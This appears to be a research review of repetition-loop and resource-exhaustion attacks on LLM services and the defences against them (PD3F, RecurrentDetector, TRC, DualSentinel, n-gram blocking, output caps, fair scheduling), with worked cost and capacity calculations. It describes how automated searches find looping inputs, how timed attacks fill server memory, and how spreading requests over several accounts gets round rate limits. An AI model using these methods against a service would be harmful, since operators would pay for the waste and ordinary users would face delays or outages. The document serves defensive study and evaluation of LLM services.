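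An attack may fail when someone repeats it. LoopLLM counted an attack as successful even if it failed in up to 13 of 16 runs. If 80% of attacks and 20% of accidental loops recurred on a second run, a recurrence would raise the probability of an attack from about 5% to 17%. Further runs would add less evidence than they would if each were independent, because some harmless inputs loop every time.

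Clustering of loops in time is also ambiguous. 9to5Google reported that some Gemini users received repeating words and gibberish over a few days, with no clear cause. A faulty software update could easily produce this. A cluster within one account would be more suspicious. If the captioning app handled a million photographs a day, accidental loops would occur less than once an hour on average, so 15 in an hour from one account would be very unlikely by chance. The user might still have uploaded 15 nearly identical photographs that all triggered the same bug.

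### The record of real attacks

The incidents and studies described so far include no confirmed case of a malicious repetition attack on a live service, but they aren't a systematic search of incident records. RECITE's runs on Hugging Face demos were researchers' tests, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek-R1 overload to ordinary demand. According to Gu and colleagues, most studies measure the extra work a model does rather than whether the service around it fails, so the research offers little evidence about how these attacks affect live services.

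A lack of reports could mean that attacks are rare or that people don't recognise them. For an attack to become public, someone has to notice the loop, identify it as an attack and publish the finding. Suppose people notice 20% of attacks, correctly identify 5% of those and publish 10% of the identified cases. A thousand attacks would then produce one public report on average, with a 37% chance of none. With ten attacks, the chance of none would be 99%. The lack of reports would therefore be only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because it would be less than three times as likely with ten attacks as with a thousand.

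The lack of reports is better evidence against very large numbers of attacks, since 100,000 attacks would produce about 100 reports under the same assumptions. The forum posts also show that customers investigate when a loop causes a large enough bill. Small attacks on a flat-rate service, or on an app whose owner doesn't check token counts, could more easily go unreported.

Providers could reduce the uncertainty by sharing their logs, but those are mostly private. The public evidence comes largely from people who had a problem, so the many posts about Gemini don't show that it loops more than its competitors. Most of the rates also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. An update can fix one bug or introduce another, so an operator can't assume that last year's accidental loop rate still applies.

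## Defence experiments: detecting and breaking loops

An operator can stop a repetition loop without knowing whether an attack or a bug caused it. Researchers have built several defences that stop loops or make wasteful users wait longer. The defences differ mainly in whether they monitor service meters, the answer text, token probabilities or the model's internals. This determines who can run them and which legitimate answers they might disrupt.

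### PD3F: scoring requests by what they use

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that assesses requests by the resources they consume rather than by their wording. The paper's lead researcher also led *Crabs*, whose AutoDoS attack is one of the three used to test the defence.

PD3F has a scheduling stage and a stage that ends runaway answers. For scheduling, the software records how long each answer took, the peak GPU memory and utilisation, and the lengths of the request and the answer. It then calculates a consumption score:

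$$I_c=\frac{\lVert (T,G,L_{\text{out}})_{\text{current}}\rVert}{\lVert (T,G,L_{\text{out}})_{\text{harmless average}}\rVert}$$

Here $T$ is the running time, $G$ the peak GPU utilisation and $L_{\text{out}}$ the answer length. A separate tendency score compares time, memory, input length and output length with their usual pattern. As written, the consumption formula combines seconds, percentages and tokens without rescaling them, so the answer length makes up most of the score when an answer has several thousand tokens.

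Each user has a reputation. Short, normal requests raise it, and a request with abnormal values on both scores lowers it sharply. The scheduler serves the users with the highest reputation first, so an attacker's later requests wait longer.

Reputation also sets a soft limit on answer length:

$$L_u=L_{\min}+\frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

$S_u$ is the user's reputation, $S_0$ is the starting reputation, $L_{\max}$ is the output cap and $L_{\min}$ is twice the average length of a harmless answer. Once an answer passes the user's limit $L_u$, the software raises the score of the end-of-sequence token. The increase depends on how far the answer has exceeded the limit and how often any single token has recurred since then. The model then usually ends the answer close to the limit.

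In the captioning app, with 40-token captions and a cap of 4,000, $L_{\min}$ would be 80. A user with half the starting reputation would have a limit of 2,040 tokens. But a new user starts with full reputation and a limit of 4,000, so an attacker's first loop would run to the cap. Anyone who could open accounts cheaply could repeat this with each new account. The provider may also treat the whole app as one customer, and then one person's malicious photographs would slow the service for all its users.

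### What PD3F gained and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested six open models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. In the main simulation, ten ordinary users sent five requests each while attackers competed for the same server. In most scenarios, PD3F completed ordinary requests more than four times as fast as a first-come-first-served queue and more than twice as fast as one that took users in turn.

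These gains would probably be smaller on a commercial service. The simulated server handled one request at a time, a setting the researchers chose to maximise the defence's effect. A single loop therefore blocked every request behind it, whereas a real server processes many requests together.

Both stages of the defence helped. Without the stage that ends runaway answers, the two Llama models took 1.3 to 3.6 times as long to process all the requests. When the researchers kept that stage but simply served users in turn, ordinary throughput fell by 25% to 65%.

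With no attack, PD3F slowed Llama 70B from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per second, a 40% drop. The other five models ranged from 5% slower to 24% faster. Llama 70B is therefore an exception to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that PD3F preserves normal performance.

PD3F recognised nearly all the attacks. The paper also claims no false positives, but 5% to 7% of the requests PD3F flagged on Mistral 7B were harmless. The paper calls this share the "FPR", which usually means the share of harmless requests that a detector flags. The paper's figure depends on how many attacks the test contains, so it can't be used to predict the number of false alarms on a real service.

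A bigger gap is that the tests included no long legitimate answers. The researchers acknowledge this and describe only the scores they would expect from a normal request for long text. Users who make such requests are the ones PD3F is most likely to penalise. Someone who asks for a long program might wait longer next time and receive a shorter answer.

One published example shows how counting tokens can reveal fluent repetition. An attack string led a model to explain the string piece by piece. The model soon began repeating that each piece was placeholder text or the same as the previous one, and continued until it had written 4,096 tokens. Every sentence was grammatical, but the token count was obviously abnormal for such a short request.

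### Self-monitoring and text scores on the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tried several older defences on Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. The GCG-DoS attack uses strings of unrelated words, and the P-DoS attack is the poisoned fine-tuning that Gao, Pang and colleagues tested in 2024. The table gives detection rates for self-monitoring and average scores for the other two methods.

| Method | Ordinary requests | AutoDoS | GCG-DoS | P-DoS |
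|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input self-monitoring | – | 100% caught | 100% caught | 0% caught |
| Output self-monitoring | – | 20%, 0% and 50% caught | 100% caught | 100% caught |
| Perplexity | 11.6 to 15.6 | 3.4 to 3.6 | 843 to 17,212 | 197 to 287 |
| "KSD" score | 0.48 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The two kinds of self-monitoring failed on different attacks. A judge that read the request recognised AutoDoS but missed P-DoS, where the fault is in the model. A judge that read the answer caught P-DoS every time but mostly missed AutoDoS, whose long answers are coherent.

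P-DoS is the closest of the three to a repetition attack, since the poisoned models in the original experiment produced repeated text. If the models in this test did the same, the 100% result is direct evidence that an AI judge can notice repetition in an answer. Nearly all the attack rates in the comparison are multiples of 10%, so the sample may have been small. The result is consistent with the LingoLoop test, where judges knew about the repetition but failed to identify its cause.

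Based on these averages, a perplexity filter with a threshold of 100 would catch GCG-DoS and P-DoS but miss AutoDoS. The paper's summary table is consistent with this, but its appendix says that the high scores of the first two attacks make perplexity filtering ineffective. The table is more plausible, because the filter works by flagging high scores.

The KSD results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call the method "Kolmogorov similarity" in one place and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, in another. Neither is the same as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a text. A complexity measure might work well on loops, because a short program can print the same sentence 400 times, but this experiment gives no evidence about that. The summary table lists KSD as effective only against P-DoS, but according to the appendix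 it was unreliable against that attack too.

### RecurrentDetector: comparing activity between tokens

PD3F updates a user's reputation only after an answer has finished. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect a loop while the model was still writing.

The study collected loops with an automated search that began with meaningless strings, kept those that led to long, self-similar answers, and combined and altered them. The search found 2,388 inputs that caused loops in eight models, including GPT-4o. On average, it needed 272 attempts to find one, compared with 1,679 for random strings. The average for random strings is too low, because they never worked on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini and the calculation counts each failure as 5,000 attempts. The number of attempts the search needed ranged from about 3 on Gemma-2 2B to 1,137 on GPT-4o.

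The project, under the name EvoGen, also reports 2,631 inputs that cause loops across ten models, including OpenAI's o1, and loops in all 21 real-world applications tested. A search can therefore find loops in many models, but these counts don't measure how often an ordinary request would cause one.

Yu and colleagues read 800 of the answers and found repetition in every one. Some of the repeats were inexact. Llama-2 7B, for example, kept explaining how to create a database table and changed only the table's name. An n-gram filter set to look for long runs could miss this, so the researchers looked inside the model instead.

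For each token, they recorded which neurons were active. The similarity of tokens $i$ and $j$ is the share of neurons in the same state, on or off, for both:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\text{number of neurons in the same state at } i \text{ and } j}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

RecurrentDetector calculates each token's highest similarity to any other token in the text. This value stayed around 0.85 in ordinary answers and rose above 0.95 in loops. A small neural network uses these values to detect whether the model is looping.

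The detector starts only after 400 tokens. In the real chatbot conversations that the researchers used, 78% of answers were shorter than that, so the detector wouldn't run on most ordinary answers. It could still stop a loop that would have reached 4,000 tokens after about 400.

### What 95% accuracy leaves out

Yu and colleagues report 95.24% accuracy, an F1 score of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. If all three come from the same test, we can work out what the errors were. With $TP$ for loops caught, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for missed loops,

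$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

The errors, $FP+FN$, make up 4.76% of all answers, so an F1 score of 0.87 means that about 15.9% of all answers were loops that the detector caught. The false-positive rate then gives the remaining numbers. For every 1,000 answers, they are approximately:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 159 | 27 |
| Ordinary answers | 21 | 793 |

The detector therefore missed about one loop in seven. Its accuracy looks better because most answers were ordinary. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 81% of the time.

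False alarms could be a greater problem on a general-purpose assistant than on the captioning app. If 22% of the assistant's answers passed 400 tokens and the detector wrongly stopped 2.6% of those, it would interrupt about 5,700 useful answers per million requests. The captioning app would have almost no false alarms, because an ordinary caption ends long before the check begins. Skipping short answers gives the detector an advantage over the activation monitor tested on LingoLoop, which checked answers of every length.

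### Tokenwise Residual Comparison: weakening the loop signal

In September 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried to make loops less likely by changing the model's calculations. Their method, Tokenwise Residual Comparison (TRC), uses the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Each layer of the model adds to these numbers and passes them to the next layer.

If a model is repeating "flowers", for example, TRC compares what a layer adds at one "flowers" with what it adds at the next. In a loop, the additions hardly change, while in an ordinary answer they change more as the text progresses. TRC searches for a layer where the change is unusually small and stays similar over the next few layers.

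This search led to the first four layers for runaway loops, in all the models and attacks compared, and to layers 9 to 18 for ordinary answers. TRC then shrinks 5% of the numbers entering the chosen layer's addition step by about 73%. The operator finds these settings once and applies them to every request, so TRC works without detecting whether a particular answer is a loop, but it slightly alters the model for everyone.

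Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the link between these numbers and looping directly by replacing the selected numbers in looping answers with values from a normal run. This ended the repetition in 80% of cases, compared with 40% when they replaced as many randomly chosen numbers. When they added the attack's values to a normal run, the answer broke off early but did not loop. The selected numbers therefore help sustain a loop but aren't enough to start one.

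To test whether legitimate repetition looks like an attack, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL 3B to describe a picture and then write one word exactly ten times. The pattern across layers resembled the pattern for ordinary answers, which suggests that the early signal reflects more than repeated words. But they used only five requests, all on one small model, and writing a word ten times is a poor test of the repetition in a long table or program.

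The attacks were also simple, because the researchers kept only loops in which one or two tokens repeated at least ten times in a row. They therefore did not test the fluent sentence loops that the covertness claim depends on.

### How simpler rules compared

These are the loop rates on three vision-language models. "Optimised text" is a string found by search, similar to GCG-DoS. Truncation stops an answer at a fixed length, and n-gram blocking prevents the model from writing the same run of $n$ tokens twice.

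| Model and attack | No defence | TRC | Truncation | N-gram blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B, RECITE picture | 92% | 16% | 92% | 4% |
| InstructBLIP 7B, optimised text | 96% | 56% | 96% | 4% |
| InstructBLIP 7B, LoopLLM | 100% | 60% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, RECITE picture | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, optimised text | 100% | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, LoopLLM | 32% | 28% | 32% | 0% |
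| LLaVA-1.5 7B, RECITE picture | 88% | 8% | 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, optimised text | 76% | 0% | 76% | 0% |

TRC cut the average loop rate from 85.5% to 28.5%. The paper reports this as a 57% reduction, which matches the fall in percentage points, but the relative reduction is two-thirds. The effect varied widely between attacks. On Qwen, TRC removed every loop caused by RECITE pictures but only one in eight of those caused by LoopLLM.

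This may be partly because the researchers chose TRC's settings for these models using RECITE pictures. On new RECITE pictures, the average loop rate fell from 93% to 8%. On the two text attacks, which the researchers did not use to choose the settings, it fell only from 81% to 41%. An operator who chooses settings using one attack might therefore get much weaker protection against another.

N-gram blocking did better than TRC in six of the eight comparisons and equalled it in the other two. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such direct rules give stronger results. Blocking also shortened the attacked answers to between 7 and 40 tokens on average.

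That success may not carry over to other attacks. LingoLoop kept the same Qwen model generating text up to the cap even under a ban on repeated token pairs. The attacks in the TRC study relied more directly on the short repeats that this ban forbids.

Truncation does not prevent repetition, so it hardly changed the loop rate, but it did reduce the number of wasted tokens. On Qwen, RECITE answers fell from 4,096 tokens to 62. The averages suggest the researchers used a limit of 62 tokens for RECITE and 1,241 for optimised text on the same model. A real operator would have to choose a limit without knowing which attack was coming.

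Changing a model's internals can also make looping worse. The researchers adapted AUSteer, a method that adjusts individual activation values, as another comparison. On Qwen, it raised LoopLLM's loop rate from 32% to 84% and the average answer length from 1,395 tokens to the 4,096-token cap.

### Why short answers can't reveal much harm

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured any harm to ordinary users with 200 questions from ScienceQA, which has science questions with pictures, and 200 from TextVQA, which has questions about text in photographs.

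| Defence | ScienceQA | TextVQA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Truncation | 82.0% | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| N-gram blocking | 82.0% | 78.5% | 80.25% |
| AUSteer | 76.0% | 60.5% | 68.25% |
| TRC | 81.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

TRC reduced the number of correct answers by one on each set, and n-gram blocking reduced it by one in total. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On these results, n-gram blocking stops more loops than TRC and does no more harm to ordinary users.

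But the ordinary answers in a related accuracy test averaged only about two tokens. A two-token answer is too short to repeat a phrase, so n-gram blocking would have nothing to block. The questions can reveal general damage to the model, as they did for AUSteer, but they can't show whether a defence ruins code, tables or lists.

N-gram blocking could do serious harm there. Many programs contain several loops that begin with `for (int i = 0;`, which is more than four tokens in most models. With $n$ set to 4, the model couldn't write that line a second time and would have to change a variable name, alter the spacing or make a mistake. A table with "not available" in three neighbouring columns would cause similar trouble. The user who asked Cursor for an address with more than 80 zeros in a row could never get it.

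Captions can also get worse, as they did under Fu and colleagues' ban on repeated pairs. A larger $n$ would interfere less but allow more repetition before the rule took effect. RECITE's sliding-window penalty is gentler because it discourages repeated runs without forbidding them.

A better test would use tasks in which the correct answer is long and repetitive. Researchers could ask for programs that can be tested automatically, tables with known contents and lists in a fixed format, then compare the results with and without each defence. They would also need enough examples to detect a small loss in quality. For PD3F, Zhang and colleagues checked answer quality on three question sets with only 100 examples each. Score changes ranged from a 9-point loss to an 18-point gain, which suggests that chance could hide moderate harm.

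TRC could have an advantage on long answers if its early signal distinguishes wanted repetition from a runaway loop. So far, the evidence on text models comes from MMLU exam questions. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on DeepSeek-Llama 8B and did not fall on the other four models. TRC also reduced Qwen2.5 3B's writing speed by 13%. The researchers call the effect on speed negligible, perhaps because Llama-3.2 3B became slightly faster.

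### DualSentinel: low entropy through an API

RecurrentDetector and TRC need access to the model's internals, which the captioning company doesn't have. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed for customers of hosted models. It needs only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which some providers return with the answer.

DualSentinel calculates entropy from the model's token probabilities. Entropy normally rises and falls during an answer, but it stays very low when an attack forces the model to reproduce a fixed text. The detector raises an alarm when average entropy over the last five tokens stays below 0.01 and remains steady for six steps.

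An ordinary answer can also be very predictable, for instance when it contains a well-known phrase. So after an alarm, DualSentinel stops the answer and resends the request with an added instruction to rephrase the task. If the low entropy returns, DualSentinel reports an attack. Otherwise, it lets the model complete the original request.

Pang and colleagues designed the detector for backdoors, which attackers plant during training, and for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in the input. In their main experiments, the attacks made the model write a chosen sentence, link or phrase, so the results don't measure how well the detector works on loops. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, it caught about 97% of the attacks on two Llama-2 models and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless requests. On two Qwen2.5 models, it wrongly flagged 3% to 8%. The abstract describes false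 positives as "near-zero", which greatly understates the Llama-2 rate.

The basic signal should apply to loops, because entropy also falls as text repeats. But the threshold of 0.01 may be too strict, because entropy falls that low only when the most likely token has a probability of at least 99.8%. If that probability were 95%, as in the worked examples of loops above, entropy would be at least 0.2 and the detector would never raise an alarm. LoopLLM's answers had average entropies of 0.082 and 0.147, well above the threshold, though parts of them may have been lower. Raising the threshold would catch more loops but also flag more ordinary answers.

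The second run could be a worse problem. Rewording the question made LingoLoop pictures much less effective. If the added instruction had a similar effect, the loop would often disappear in the second run, and DualSentinel would treat the request as harmless and restart the original answer, including the loop. Against repetition attacks, the captioning company would do better to end the answer after the first alarm, if its ordinary captions rarely caused one.

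### Who can use each defence

| Defence | What it reads or changes | Who can run it | Main cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD3F | Time, GPU use, token counts, end-token score | Whoever runs the model | Longer waits and shorter answers after a long request |
| Output self-monitoring | Answer text | Anyone who receives the full answer | An extra model call |
| N-gram blocking | Tokens written so far | Whoever controls token selection | Damaged code, tables and lists |
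| Truncation | Token count | Anyone who can set the output cap | Incomplete long answers |
| RecurrentDetector | Neuron activity | Whoever runs the model | Some long answers cut off |
| TRC | Residual stream | Whoever runs the model | Slight changes to every answer |
| DualSentinel | Token probabilities | API customers who receive them | A second run after a false alarm |

For a customer such as the captioning company, truncation is the easiest option. It needs no special access, and a limit of a few hundred tokens would leave nearly every normal caption intact. The customer can use DualSentinel only if the provider returns token probabilities, and self-monitoring means paying for another model. The other defences depend on the provider.

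The experiments provide little evidence about attackers who know which defence they face. Zhang and colleagues did not test PD3F against such an attacker, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test TRC against one. Yu and colleagues collected their loops with a search that ignored the detector. Pang and colleagues' main comparison likewise used existing backdoor and injection methods. These detection rates are therefore best read as results against attackers who don't adapt.

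Some attackers would adapt, as Liu and colleagues did when they designed ReasoningBomb to avoid the repetition that simple filters catch. N-gram blocking and TRC would probably do little against long answers that don't loop. A defence based on length or resource use has a better chance, because the attack has to consume a lot of computation however it is worded. PD3F's results on AutoDoS support this. It caught at least 90% of those attacks on every model, while judges that read the answers caught between none and half.

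## Load tests: what the operator sees and what limits contain

An operator with no detector can still limit how much of a server one person occupies. How much this helps depends on how many requests an attack needs and how long useful answers have to be.

### How few requests can fill a server

Suppose a server can write 100 answers at once, at 50 tokens a second each. Each unfinished answer occupies one of 100 slots. A loop of 32,000 tokens holds its slot for 640 seconds, so an attacker who starts one every 6.4 seconds eventually holds every slot. With $S$ slots, $v$ tokens a second per slot and loops of $L$ tokens, the number of requests the attacker must send each second is

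$$r=\frac{Sv}{L}.$$

| Output cap | Time a loop holds a slot | Requests needed to fill the server | Accounts needed at 10 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 640 seconds | 1 every 6.4 seconds | 1 |
| 2,048 tokens | 41 seconds | 1 every 0.41 seconds | 15 |
| 200 tokens | 4 seconds | 25 every second | 150 |

This assumes that every request loops to the cap and that the speed stays constant. Real servers slow down as they fill up, so each loop would hold its slot longer and the attacker would need fewer requests.

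The attack could be hard to see on a chart of incoming requests. If ordinary users keep 60 slots busy with 300-token answers, they send about 600 requests a minute. An attacker could fill the other 40 slots by starting one 32,000-token loop every 16 seconds, which takes fewer than four requests a minute. The request rate would rise by 0.6%, while the number of busy slots would rise by two-thirds over about ten minutes.

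GPU utilisation can also be a poor indicator of an attack. A loop mainly keeps the processors busy for longer, which may be why utilisation rose by only 3 to 10 percentage points in the RECITE tests. Tokens per request and the share of answers that reach the cap would change much more, though neither shows whether someone caused the loop deliberately.

### ThinkTrap: an attack at ten requests a minute

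Many services limit how many requests an account may send each minute. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the LoopLLM group) argue in *ThinkTrap* that such limits leave services exposed, because a few requests can use a great deal of computation. If each answer may have 32,768 tokens, a limit of ten requests a minute allows 327,680 tokens a minute. Ten ordinary answers of 300 tokens each would total 3,000, less than a hundredth of that.

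ThinkTrap searches automatically for short inputs that lead to long answers, without access to the model's parameters. The researchers tried it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Finding a working input cost at most about $0.44 at mid-2025 prices. Inputs made for one model usually failed on unrelated ones, where most answers stayed under 800 tokens.

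The researchers ran the load tests only on their own servers. In the first test, they ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and sent it 100 attack requests at ten a minute. Waiting times rose steadily, and memory use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 GB to 8 GB. After about 80 requests, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

Li and colleagues then repeated the test with lower output caps. The server stayed stable with a cap of 128 tokens but slowed significantly at 256, and a cap of 1,024 was almost as bad as none. They conclude that output caps are a poor defence, because only an unrealistically low one worked.

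The server's low capacity probably explains much of this. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to only 43 tokens a second in total, whereas the server in the example above can generate 5,000. Ordinary users might have overloaded it too, since ten requests a minute with 298-token answers, the average for Llama-2 13B in the LoopLLM tests, would need about 50 tokens a second. The paper doesn't describe a run with ordinary requests for comparison.

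In the best-known result, throughput fell to as little as 1% of its original level. The abstract reports this right after mentioning commercial services, but the researchers didn't load-test any of those services. It's also unclear which of their own servers produced the figure. The introduction describes 16 Ascend processors and five requests a minute, while the detailed tests used other hardware and ten requests a minute.

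The second test compared two defences on a stronger server, which ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B processors. One defence was a detector that stopped an answer when the same four-token sequences recurred too often. The service still collapsed after dozens of attack requests, because the answers repeated the same ideas in different words. The detector also lowered throughput from the start.

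The other defence limited each request to 1,024 tokens at a time, then let other requests go first. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it, but it slowed long answers for legitimate users. Li and colleagues expect it to struggle against several attackers at once. They describe the method inconsistently. In one passage the server pauses an answer and resumes it later, and in another it ends the answer, which would make the method a cap of 1,024 tokens.

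Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their conference slides that rate limits and simple filters are insufficient. The slot calculation supports this conclusion for limits that count only requests, since one account could fill the example server with 9.4 requests a minute.

ThinkTrap's answers do not have to be repetitive, although the researchers saw repetitive patterns at low temperatures. The load results should still apply to repetition attacks, because a token in a loop takes up a slot and memory like any other. The repeat detector's failure is much less relevant, since such a detector is designed to find exact loops.

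### When long answers delay other people

The first ThinkTrap server ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library. Large services use software built to serve many people at once, and in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that such software can keep attacks from slowing other users much. They ran Qwen3 8B with 16 slots on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Even when LoopLLM attacks made up 50% to 75% of requests, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

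The protection comes from continuous batching. Older software started a group of requests together and waited for the longest answer to finish before starting the next group. With continuous batching, the server checks after every token whether an answer has finished and, if one has, immediately gives its slot to the next request. A loop therefore occupies one slot while short answers pass through the others.

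Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the average delay that one attack request causes:

$$\text{extra wait}\le\frac{T_{\text{read}}}{B}.$$

Here $T_{\text{read}}$ is the time the server takes to read the attack request, and $B$ is the number of slots. If reading takes 100 milliseconds and there are 16 slots, the extra wait is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes. But this limit holds only while the server has memory to spare and, on average, more than one free slot. The attacker in the 100-slot example fills every slot, so the limit doesn't apply there.

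Memory can also run out before the slots do. The server stores intermediate results for every token of each unfinished answer in the key-value cache, so a loop takes up more memory as it grows. If 32,000-token loops filled all 100 slots, the cache would hold about 1.6 million tokens on average. With answers capped at 2,048 tokens, it would hold about 100,000. When the cache is full, vLLM stops admitting new requests and may interrupt answers and have to recompute them later.

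This happened often in Wang and colleagues' main experiments. The table gives the average wait for the first token, in seconds. The last column is for an attack they designed, which times its requests to keep the memory nearly full.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | Timed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 5.31 |

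These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that older attacks are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems. LoopLLM, an older attack, multiplied the average wait on Qwen3 8B by 12, and about 1% of ordinary requests waited 58 seconds or more. On the DeepSeek model, another older attack caused an average wait of 13.29 seconds, longer than the average wait under the timed attack in the table.

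SGLang, another serving program, seems more vulnerable in some cases. On SGLang, LoopLLM raised the average wait on Gemma to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for the timed attack. Wang and colleagues explain that SGLang reserves memory in advance for the tokens a request may still produce, up to 4,096 per request, so requests that allow long answers can use up the memory budget before the model generates the answers. A lower cap should help even before a loop starts, because the server reserves less memory.

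A long answer therefore delays other users mainly when slots or memory run short. On a large service with plenty of both, a repetition attack would mostly cost money.

### Countermeasures in the serving software

Wang and colleagues tested the timed attack against more hardware while keeping its strength fixed. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced waiting times, and using eight neutralised the attack. An attacker could respond by sending more requests, but would have to pay more.

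Operators could also limit how much cache memory one person or organisation can occupy. Limits per account are weaker, because an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. Operators could let small requests go ahead of a large one that doesn't yet fit in memory. This would remove most of the wait for the first token, but the loops already running would still slow down everyone's later tokens.

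When memory runs out, vLLM usually interrupts the answer that started most recently, which may belong to an ordinary user. The server could instead interrupt the answer that uses the most memory. This would interrupt loops more often, but also legitimate long documents. Wang and colleagues did not test this change, and they ran all their attack experiments on a single machine with eight GPUs.

### Why a low cap doesn't suit every task

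A cap of 2,048 tokens would make the example server about 16 times as hard to fill as a cap of 32,000, but it would also cut off many useful answers. A reasoning model may need thousands of tokens before it starts its reply, and a coding assistant may have to write several long files. Wang and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro allows about 65,000 output tokens, and argue that strict limits conflict with how people increasingly use these models.

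A cap that is slightly too low can even increase total computation. Suppose a program needs 10,000 tokens and the cap is 8,000. The user receives an unfinished program and tries again with a higher cap, so the model writes 18,000 tokens in all. With a reasoning model, the hidden reasoning may use up the entire cap and leave no room for an answer.

Only one model tested by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, resisted all the attacks. Ordinary users waited no longer than usual for the first token, although later tokens took up to 78% longer. The researchers attribute its resistance to a limit of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to stop early. The long answers in their own attack were typically 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, within the limit, so stopping early probably mattered more.

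Operators can set a different cap for each task. A classifier might need 20 tokens, a captioning service 200 and a coding assistant 32,000. vLLM also has a separate limit for reasoning tokens. Per-task caps work well when the task is known in advance. With a general-purpose assistant it often isn't, and an attacker can choose whichever task has the highest cap.

### What the official guidance covers

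OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, offers the most practical guidance. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled computation. It recommends request quotas, timeouts, per-user resource limits, and monitoring for unusual use.

The 2025 entry recommends limiting the size of inputs but doesn't explicitly mention an output cap. A timeout can limit output instead, since a model generating 50 tokens a second produces 3,000 tokens in 60 seconds. But a timeout in the captioning app would save money only if the provider stopped generating when the app disconnected.

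OWASP also advises providers to restrict access to token probabilities, because attackers can use them to copy a model. This conflicts with DualSentinel, which needs those probabilities, though a provider could run such a detector itself.

The risk rose from tenth in the 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that the new entry focuses on attacks that cost the victim much more than the attacker, and on the resources that reasoning models consume. The entry covers all kinds of excessive use, so its higher ranking isn't evidence that repetition attacks have become more common.

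Agents that repeat tool calls need limits beyond an output cap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends blocking runaway agents and requiring a person to approve expensive actions.

The main government taxonomy is less useful for choosing settings. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published it to give researchers a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. Its glossary describes an *energy-latency attack* as one that negates hardware optimisations and so increases delay, temperature and energy use. This description fits the original sponge examples better than it fits a loop, which can waste computation even when every optimisation works normally.

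*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) matches energy-latency attacks to NIST's category NISTAML.014 and to "Cost Harvesting" in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Shared labels could help companies compare incidents, but a company first has to decide that an incident was an attack.

### Caps, budgets and spending limits in the captioning app

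Suppose the captioning app processes a million photographs a day with 40-token captions, and its provider charges $10 per million output tokens. (Li and colleagues list about that price for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025.) The normal bill for captions is then $400 a day. An attacker uploads a photograph that causes a loop every 16 seconds, or 5,400 a day:

| Output cap | Tokens wasted per day | Added cost per day |
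|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 172.8 million | $1,728 |
| 4,000 | 21.6 million | $216 |
| 200 | 1.08 million | $10.80 |

A cap of 200 tokens allows a caption five times the normal length and removes over 99% of the waste possible with a cap of 32,000. The company can usually set the cap in each request to the provider. The cap doesn't stop the attacker from uploading more photographs, so the company also needs a limit for each uploader.

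A daily budget of 10,000 tokens per uploader would allow 250 ordinary captions or 50 looping captions that reach the 200-token cap. The attacker would then need 108 accounts to continue at the same rate. The app should reserve 200 tokens before each caption starts and return any unused tokens afterward, so that simultaneous uploads can't exceed the budget. The budget offers little protection if new accounts are free and easy to open.

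The company has to enforce this budget itself, because the provider sees all the uploaders as one customer. A budget enforced by the provider for the whole app would limit the company's losses, but one attacker could use it up and leave every other user without captions.

A spending limit has the same drawback. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the attack and normal use together would cost $2,128 a day. If the company had set a hard limit of $600 a day, the app would reach it in under seven hours and then stop working for everyone for the next 17. A warning set to trigger well below the hard limit would give the company time to respond, if somebody reads it and the billing data is up to date.

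### Sharing the queue fairly

When requests have to wait, a fair scheduler can count the tokens each account has received and serve the account with the lowest count first. Unlike PD3F, it doesn't depend on which requests look abnormal. If 20 accounts always had requests waiting, one attacker among them would get about a twentieth of the server's capacity.

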